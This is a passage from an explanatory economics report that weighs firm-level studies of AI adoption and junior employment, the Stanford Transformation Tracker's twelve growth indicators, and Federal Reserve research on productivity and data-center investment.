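Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment at adopters and non-adopters moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. In the first quarter of 2023, it began to fall at adopters relative to non-adopters. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to do so.

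They also measured how junior employment changed relative to senior employment within each firm, and compared that change between adopters and non-adopters. This removes the effect of any shock that hits a firm's junior and senior staff equally, such as losing a big customer. The estimated loss of junior jobs was again about 9%.

The pattern also resembles the one in the ADP records. Most of the decline in junior employment came from weaker hiring, and junior departures also fell. At employers that adopted AI, junior employment fell by roughly 7% in highly exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for the same difference at non-adopters.

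#### Ramp's customers

Over the two years after adoption, total employment at high-intensity adopters was on average 10.2% higher than would be expected from the comparison group's path. The gains grew from about 2% three months after adoption to 32% after 18 months. They were statistically significant only in the information sector, which includes many software firms.

High-intensity adopters had an average of 27 employees before adoption, compared with 193 at the other adopters. Multiplying these averages by the number of firms in each group suggests that high-intensity firms employed only about 5% of all the adopters' workers. The title of Ramp's announcement of the study, *Companies hire more after AI adoption*, is therefore too broad. About 70% of the adopters showed no significant change in employment, and at those firms the entry-level share of the workforce fell by about half a percentage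 point.

Ramp and Revelio, which employ the three researchers, both sell products based on this kind of data. The results are still worth considering, and the paper states clearly how unusual the adopters are. But it also advises young people choosing between similar employers to pick the one that uses AI. That advice is hard to justify when most adopters did not add entry-level jobs.

### Why the answers differ

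The two American studies reach conflicting results even though both use workforce data from Revelio and define junior workers as those in the bottom two of its seven seniority levels. The conflict must therefore come mostly from which firms they study and how they identify adopters.

Firm size probably explains much of the difference between these findings. On average, firms that advertised for an AI integrator had about five times as many jobs as other firms in the sample, while Ramp's high-intensity adopters were mostly small, growing businesses. A company with 5,000 employees can use AI to get by with fewer graduate recruits, whereas a software company with 20 employees may use it to build a product sooner and then need people to sell it. Executives' forecasts show a similar split between large and small companies.

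The studies' measures of adoption also reflect different degrees of commitment. An employer can encourage chatbot use with a single email, but a firm that hires someone to build AI into its operations is more likely to be redesigning jobs. This may explain why the integrator study found a larger effect than the Danish one. Spending is harder to interpret, because $33.67 per employee could pay for a system that replaces work or for a coding tool that a growing team shares.

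Denmark's labor laws are a less convincing explanation. Humlum and Vestergaard describe hiring and firing costs there as low and similar to those in the United States, so Danish employers could have cut junior hiring. Hosseini and Lichtinger also cite a Swedish study by Lodefalk and colleagues, who found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations fell by about 5.5% relative to less exposed ones at the same employers. The age pattern therefore also appears outside the United States, although the Swedish researchers compared occupations by exposure, not employers by adoption.

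The different periods covered don't explain much of the gap between the American and Danish results either. The American decline had reached about 9% by the middle of 2024, and the Danish data run to the end of that year, so a similar effect in Denmark should have been visible. Later data could still change the Danish result, since AI agents that work for hours without supervision arrived after the study ended.

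### Firms choose whether to adopt

Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that comparing adopters with non-adopters is a promising way to identify AI's effects. But they cite Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), who raise four problems in *AI and Labor Around the World*: employers choose whether to adopt, researchers measure adoption poorly, firms may react to AI before they adopt it, and one firm's adoption can affect jobs at other firms.

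Firms that adopt AI may already differ from those that do not, which can seriously distort comparisons between them. Among Ramp's customers, the median high-intensity adopter grew by 8.9% in the year before adoption, and the median among other adopters was 5.4%. Firms that never adopted grew by 1.6%. About 34% of adopters had venture capital backing, compared with 9.5% of firms that never adopted.

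Kharazian and colleagues therefore compare adopters mainly with firms that adopted later and then spent a similar amount on AI per employee. Lower-spending adopters seem to have gained 6.5% in headcount relative to firms that never adopted, but their change relative to later adopters was −0.6%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Using later adopters doesn't fully solve the problem for high-intensity firms. Before adoption, their headcount differed significantly from the comparison group's in 3 of the 11 months tested. At the usual 5% error rate, chance alone would produce an average of about 0.5 such months, although neighboring months aren't independent. Adoption may also coincide with other events. For example, a startup with 25 employees might raise money in March, buy AI tools in April and hire three people by December, while a similar startup raises money a year later.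 In the comparison, the first startup's 12% growth would look like an effect of AI, although the funding caused it.

Selection is also a problem for the integrator study, but it may bias the result in the opposite direction. Its adopters were adding senior staff faster than other firms, and general growth would tend to hide a loss of junior jobs. A more worrying possibility is that the adopters were technology companies correcting for excess hiring during the pandemic. Hosseini and Lichtinger compare firms within the same industry to reduce this risk. They also tested how junior employment responds to unexpected interest-rate changes and found no evidence of a difference between adopters and other firms.

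Neither check can rule out a change in strategy. A company whose new chief executive decides to employ fewer people might advertise for an AI integrator and cut its graduate intake in the same month, even if the AI system never works.

The Danish workplaces look more comparable. Within an occupation, firms' age, size, productivity and other observable traits explain only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement to use AI. Many employers with similar observable traits made different choices, which is what a difference-in-differences study needs.

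### Employers without AI that use AI

Errors in measuring adoption tend to make its effect look smaller, because some firms that use AI are counted as non-adopters. Hosseini and Lichtinger acknowledge that they miss "silent" adoption, where employees use AI tools that the firm hasn't formally integrated. Ramp's payment records also miss the use of free tools.

In the Danish comparison group, where employers took no initiative on chatbots, about 41% of workers had still used one for work and 7% did so daily. Encouragement alone raised those figures to 76% and 18%. If chatbots affected employment in proportion to the share of workers who had tried them, comparing these two groups would capture less than half of the effect. The result is therefore good evidence that encouraging chatbot use doesn't reduce young people's employment, but weaker evidence that chatbots have no such effect.

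The timing of adoption is also uncertain. Hosseini and Lichtinger's main comparison puts a firm in the adopter group from the start even if it first advertised for an AI integrator in late 2024, so its junior hiring in early 2023 counts as part of the decline. To address this, they also lined firms up by the date of their first integrator ad. Junior employment started to fall about two quarters after the ad and was 8% lower after eight quarters, with no significant difference beforehand. This is better evidence for an effect of adoption than the main comparison, although a firm may have started using AI well before it placed the ad.

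### Cutting jobs before AI can do them

Firms may stop hiring, or become more cautious about permanent hires, because they expect AI to do the work soon. American executives surveyed by the Atlanta Fed (2026), for instance, expected AI to reduce their headcounts over the next three years.

A comparison of adopters and non-adopters can completely miss AI's effect on hiring if non-adopters also cut hiring in anticipation of AI. Suppose two banks each cut their graduate intake from 100 to 80, one after buying an AI system and the other while waiting for a better model. The difference between them is zero, even if AI caused the loss of all 40 jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard accept that such behavior would push their estimates towards zero, and they list anticipatory hiring freezes among the possible causes of the Danish decline.

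Hosseini and Lichtinger think employers' expectations of AI may explain why junior employment fell so soon after ChatGPT's release, when few firms can have automated much. They can't test this directly. If they are right, part of the decline could reverse once employers discover that they overestimated AI. Their study would also underestimate the total effect, because the firms without integrators that it uses for comparison may also have cut junior employment in anticipation of AI.

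### Jobs that move between firms

AI adoption at one firm can change employment at its competitors. For example, one of two marketing agencies with 100 employees each might adopt AI, win customers from the other and grow to 110 employees while its rival shrinks to 90. A difference-in-differences comparison would show a gain of 20 percentage points, but the two agencies would still have 200 employees in total. The growth at Ramp's high-intensity adopters could partly come from winning customers from competitors, so it doesn't show that the economy would gain jobs if every firm spent as much on AI.

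Comparing employers that adopt AI with those that do not estimates how employment at adopters changed relative to other firms, but not how AI changed employment across all firms. Economists call this the "missing intercept" problem.

Humlum and Vestergaard argue that such spillovers have been small in Denmark. The 11 exposed occupations kept a stable 20% share of the country's total hours and earnings, and 99.5% of workers who hadn't used chatbots said AI had not affected their pay. This is reassuring about exposed occupations as a whole but less so about young people, because a shift from younger to older workers within those occupations could leave the total unchanged.

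The problem affects the Stanford results too, since junior jobs may have moved from ADP's long-standing clients to new businesses. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that applications to start businesses have been well above their pre-pandemic level. They also cite early evidence that startups built around AI have fewer and more senior workers. If that is right, the new firms may not replace many of the missing junior jobs.

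### How much of the national decline could adopters explain?

Even in the study with the largest losses, the adopters it identifies don't appear to account for most of young Americans' difficulties. A 9% fall in junior employment at firms with 16% of the jobs would lower junior employment overall by only about 1.4%, assuming that these firms employ a typical share of junior workers. In the Stanford paper's sample, the more exposed occupations had a shortfall equal to about 12% of all early-career employment by June 2026. That is a much larger number, though the comparison is rough because the two figures cover different workers and periods.

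If AI caused most of the shortfall, much of its effect must have come from firms that never advertised for an integrator but used AI less visibly or held back hiring in anticipation of it. Otherwise, most of the shortfall has other causes, such as remote work or disrupted education. The adoption studies can't yet distinguish between these possibilities.

### Stanford's comparison of states

The Stanford researchers can't repeat these studies with ADP's records, because ADP hides the employers' identities.

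The Stanford–ADP Indicators compare states by Claude usage, not employers by AI adoption. Employment among the most exposed early-career workers fell about 19% in the "leading" states, the top of four tiers, and fell least in the "emerging" states, the bottom tier.

This 19% is a simple decline in one group. The paper's headline figure is also 19%, but it measures the kept-pace gap. Across all states, early-career employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles combined.

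A difference-in-differences estimate would compare the gap between the most and least exposed occupations in the leading states with the same gap in the emerging states. Suppose young people's employment in the leading states fell by 19% in the most exposed occupations and 5% in the least exposed, while in the emerging states it fell by 6% in the most exposed and rose by 8% in the least exposed. The gap would be 14 points in both groups of states. The leading states would have had a worse job market for young people, with no sign that AI usage made exposed jobs any worse.

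Sorting the states by region instead of by Claude usage gives an equally striking result. The same group's employment fell by about 21% in the West, more than in the leading tier, and by only 7% in the South. Claude usage may therefore be a proxy for other regional differences. The usage data also come from February 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release.

Most importantly, each state contains both adopters and non-adopters. An employer in a leading state may never have bought an AI product, while one in an emerging state may have rebuilt its customer service around AI. The comparison assigns each employer the average usage of its state's residents, so it can't show whether the missing junior jobs are at the firms that use AI. ADP could in principle make it possible to check this by adding adoption data to its clients' records before removing their names.

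## Economy-wide statistics: the Transformation Tracker

National statistics avoid the problem of jobs that move between firms, because a loss at one firm and an equal gain at its rival cancel out. The 12 series in the Transformation Tracker are mostly national, but none measures employment. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab uses them to look for a transformation at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution but far faster.

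### How capital could drive growth alone

Capital means machines, buildings and software, including AI. More capital is usually of limited use without more workers. For example, a taxi company with 100 drivers gains little from a 101st car.

Suppose a robot can do any job a person can. It costs five units of output to build and produces one unit a year, as a person does. Ignoring wear and tear, an economy that invests a quarter of its output in robots can grow by 5% a year (0.25 ÷ 5) without more workers. If better technology doubles what each robot produces, growth doubles to 10%. If the technology keeps improving, the growth rate keeps rising, which economists call explosive growth.

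In an economy with 100 people and 100 of the original robots, half of all income goes to the robots' owners. With 900 robots they get 90%, and with 9,900 they get 99%. The theory therefore implies that capital's share of income heads towards 100%. The people could still earn as much as before, because their share shrinks only as total income grows.

Robots don't have to be perfect substitutes for people. What matters is the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily firms can replace labor with capital. In a standard model:

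capital's share ÷ labor's share = constant × (capital per worker)^((σ − 1)/σ)

If capital starts with 40% of income and capital per worker quadruples, its share rises to 57% when σ is 2 but falls to 14% when σ is 0.5. Growth in capital per worker can push capital's share toward 100% only if σ is above 1.

The Nobel laureate William Nordhaus proposed six tests of whether such an "economic singularity" was approaching and concluded in 2021 that it was not near. According to *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post about his work, the data contradicted four of his six predictions, and the best estimates of σ were below 1. The two predictions that fit the data implied that growth would take a century or more to exceed 20% a year.

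Capital could come to dominate production even if σ is low today. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), capital and labor can complement each other at any given level of automation, but more data and capital let machines do more tasks, until capital dominates.

The Stanford lab tracks three of Nordhaus's six signs: faster productivity growth, a rising capital share and a rising share of information capital. It leaves out the elasticity of substitution (σ) because timely, consistent estimates are hard to maintain. The dashboard therefore tracks the expected results of easy substitution without measuring substitution directly. Those results can have other causes, such as higher profit margins, which can raise the capital share without any automation.

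### The 12 indicators

The lab added more series to Nordhaus's three signs. The table shows the ratings at launch, which the lab dates to May 2026, and in the latest known update, on 1 July.

| Indicator | Why it might rise | May | 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Labor no longer limits production | Neutral | Neutral |
| Total factor productivity growth | The economy becomes more efficient | Neutral | Neutral |
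| Labor productivity growth | Machines produce more per hour of human work | Neutral | Neutral |
| Real 10-year interest rate | Capital earns more, and people expecting higher incomes save less | Neutral | Mild |
| Capital share of income | Capital replaces labor | Strong | Strong |
| Capital share in electronics, including suppliers | Machines make machines | Neutral | Neutral |
| Highest such share in any sector | Machines run a whole supply chain | Neutral | Neutral |
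| Information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment | Firms buy more chips and servers | Mild | Mild |
| Software as a share of software and research capital | Software becomes more important | Mild | Mild |
| Software and research as a share of business capital | Intellectual property becomes more important | Strong | Strong |
| Energy consumption growth | More machines need more energy | Neutral | Neutral |
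| Electricity generation growth | Data centers need more power | Mild | Mild |

The number of neutral indicators fell from seven to six, mild ones rose from three to four, and strong ones stayed at two. The lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation in either tally. It also says on its launch page that the indicators are "not necessarily proof" of coming explosive growth.

The only change was in the interest rate, and the lab still described that evidence as "elevated but not decisively outside of the historical distribution". Expectations of AI-driven growth could raise real interest rates, but so could government borrowing or a central bank's fight against inflation. High rates are also another possible explanation for young people's job losses, so this change seems to be weak evidence of AI's effects.

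### From a series to a rating

The lab rates each indicator in five steps:

1. It converts shares to logits, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which have no upper limit. A rise from 90% to 95% then counts for more than a rise from 40% to 45%.
2. It fits a straight trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and allows for fluctuations that persist from one period to the next.
3. It simulates many alternative histories from this model and refits the trend to each, to account for uncertainty about the trend.
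4. It simulates the years after 2019 as if the series had leveled off at its 2010 trend value.
5. It compares a one-year average of the actual data with the simulated results.

The lab treats a reading at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations as strong evidence, and one from the 80th up to the 95th as mild evidence. Readings between the 20th and 80th percentiles are neutral. Readings at or below the 20th percentile are contradictory evidence, but no indicator is that low.

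Even if all 12 series had leveled off as the simulations assume, each would have a 20% chance of a mild or strong rating, so the dashboard would show 2.4 such ratings on average. The July total of six is higher, but three of the six describe the makeup of the same capital stock, so the ratings aren't six independent pieces of evidence.

### The capital share: strong evidence of an old trend

The choice of 2010 matters most for the capital share. Suppose a share has risen by 0.2 percentage points a year since 1997 and its trend value was 35% in 2010. If that trend continues, the share reaches 38.2% in 2026. Compared with a flat line at 35%, that could easily rate as strong evidence, even though the share has only followed its existing trend.

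The real capital share was also rising long before generative AI. The lab notes that it "continues its historical upward trend without signs of abatement", and its note on the other strong indicator, software and research as a share of business capital, is almost identical. So neither strong rating shows that anything changed after ChatGPT's release.

The lab deliberately chose a rule that counts the persistence of an old trend as evidence. This is defensible because decades of computerization could be the early part of the process Nordhaus described, and a test for sudden breaks would miss a gradual transformation. But a second rating that compares the data with a continuation of the old trend would be more useful for judging what generative AI has done.

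### Productivity growth: no evidence

Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the part of output growth that more labor and capital don't explain:

TFP growth = output growth − (labor's share × growth in hours) − (capital's share × growth in capital)

If output grows by 3%, hours by 1% and capital by 3%, with 60% of income going to labor, TFP grows by 1.2% and output per hour by about 2%. If a data center boom raises capital growth to 5% and output growth to 3.8%, output per hour grows by 2.8%, but TFP still grows by 1.2%.

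This distinction matters for recent American data. More investment and heavier use of equipment and labor account for much of the improvement in output per hour, according to Federal Reserve research described in International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026).

The lab rates growth in both labor productivity and total factor productivity (TFP) as neutral, with "no break from recent levels". But Syverson (2026) finds that labor productivity growth rose from about 1.5% a year in the 2010s to about 2.2% from mid-2022, and that TFP followed the same pattern. The 2010 baseline may explain the difference. Productivity grew by nearly 3% a year in the boom of 1995–2004, so a trend fitted from 1997 to 2019 slopes downward. A straight line from 3% in 1997 to 1.5% in 2019 would pass through about 2.1% in 2010, close to the recent rate of 2.2%.

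An extra 0.7 percentage points of growth a year would raise GDP per person by 7% after a decade, which is substantial but far from explosive growth. Syverson notes that past technologies raised productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 points for a decade or two without lasting harm to total employment. He thinks an increase of 5 to 10 points might be too fast for the economy to absorb.

### Computing equipment: mild evidence

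Information-processing equipment's share of business equipment fell from 2000 to 2015 and has since recovered to its level of the early 2000s. The recovery began about seven years before ChatGPT, so AI can't have started it, although data centers have probably added to it. The earlier peak didn't lead to explosive growth.

The lab values this equipment at current prices, so the share can rise when chips become more expensive, even if firms don't own more of them. 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a Chinese news account of a Federal Reserve staff paper, reports that prices in a consumer category that includes information-processing equipment rose by nearly 8% in the year to March 2026, after falling by about 3% a year over the previous three years. Business equipment prices may not have moved by the same amount, but the paper also reports higher prices for memory chips, storage devices and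 circuit boards.

### Monthly updates from slow statistics

The lab promises monthly updates, but much of the data arrives less often. The Bureau of Economic Analysis normally publishes its first GDP estimate about a month after a quarter ends, then revises it in each of the next two months and again in later years. Its annual capital stock figures usually come out the following autumn.

At the June launch, the three capital-stock indicators therefore probably described the end of 2024. They would not have included the investment surge of 2025, and most monthly updates can't change them. Interest rates are available daily, which may be why their rating was the only one to move by July. Averaging over a year reduces noise, but a sudden change then takes a year to show up fully.

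Revisions can also change measured productivity growth. In February 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate of job growth in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, according to Fortune (2026). The 403,000 jobs removed are about 0.25% of the roughly 160 million on American payrolls. If the estimates of output and hours per worker stayed the same, the revision added about a quarter of a percentage point to productivity growth that year, over a third of the acceleration that Syverson describes.

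Brynjolfsson cited the revised figures in an op-ed titled "The AI productivity take-off is finally visible". Four months later, his lab rated labor productivity growth as neutral in the tracker. The neutral rating is the safer guide, because one year's figures can change again and faster productivity growth can have causes other than AI.

### The Federal Reserve staff assessment

Carollo and three other Federal Reserve economists reached a similar overall conclusion in a paper published on 12 November 2026. They find a sharp rise in data center investment, "small and somewhat mixed" effects on the labor market, and apparently small effects on productivity so far. Most of their analysis dates from June, and the paper gives their own views, not the Fed's official position.

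Plans for new data centers exceeded $1 trillion in 2025, up from nearly $300 billion in 2024, according to 金融界. In the paper's neutral scenario, data center investment reaches an annual rate of more than $880 billion by the end of 2027, or over 2% of GDP. But about half of the spending goes to imports, so each $100 million spent raises American output by only about $50 million. Shortages of power, chips and gas turbines could also delay the projects.

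The Fed economists see some effect on early-career jobs, mainly through weaker hiring, and cite the canaries paper's earlier estimate of a 16% decline. Such a decline is hard to see in national totals. Even if AI caused the whole early-career shortfall in the Stanford payroll sample, that would be only about 0.9% of the sample's jobs (0.12 × 7.4%), accumulated over more than three years.

#### Separating AI from earlier causes

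Productivity growth picked up mostly before generative AI had spread, so Carollo and colleagues attribute the improvement to earlier factors. Syverson suggests that the increase in new businesses and job changes as the pandemic eased could be one of them. The timing is good evidence that AI didn't start the acceleration, but AI could still be helping to sustain it. Syverson thinks this becomes more plausible the longer the acceleration lasts.

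For investment, Soto and colleagues, also at the Fed, describe a method that extends the pre-2023 trend and counts spending above it as AI-related. If spending on computers would have been $230 billion on that trend but was $330 billion, the method attributes $100 billion to AI. The estimate becomes less reliable each year because firms might have departed from the trend for other reasons.

A third approach is to compare industries. If AI is raising productivity, productivity should improve most in the industries that use AI most. Soto and colleagues find faster productivity growth in highly exposed sectors, but that pattern has been fairly consistent over time, so it isn't by itself a sign of AI's effect. Syverson compares changes in sectors' contributions to productivity growth and finds a positive correlation with AI adoption, but it could be due to chance. Retail weakens the correlation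 because its contribution rose a lot even though it uses little AI. Without retail, the correlation more than doubles, but Syverson warns against relying on a result that depends on dropping a sector that doesn't fit.

In the Kansas City Fed paper *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) also link higher adoption to faster productivity growth across industries. But they find that a few industries produced most of the national gains and that adoption explains little of the shift. The best sign of an effect so far may be in the information sector. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity there has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived. AI's effects could plausibly appear first in this sector because it has many software firms, but the acceleration could have other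 causes.

#### The productivity J-curve

Official statistics may also understate AI's early benefits. Suppose a firm with 100 employees produces $10 million a year and assigns five of them to redesign its work around AI. Output falls to $9.5 million, so measured productivity falls by 5%, even though the five are building something of lasting value. Once the new system works and they return to their old jobs, output might rise to $11 million. The whole gain then appears as higher productivity, although part of it is a return on the earlier, uncounted investment.

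Economists call this dip and later rise the productivity J-curve. Syverson says the understatement lasted well over a decade for some earlier technologies. A neutral productivity rating therefore doesn't show that AI has had no effect. But the J-curve isn't evidence that AI is working either, because measured productivity would also be weak if firms were spending heavily on AI systems that never paid off.
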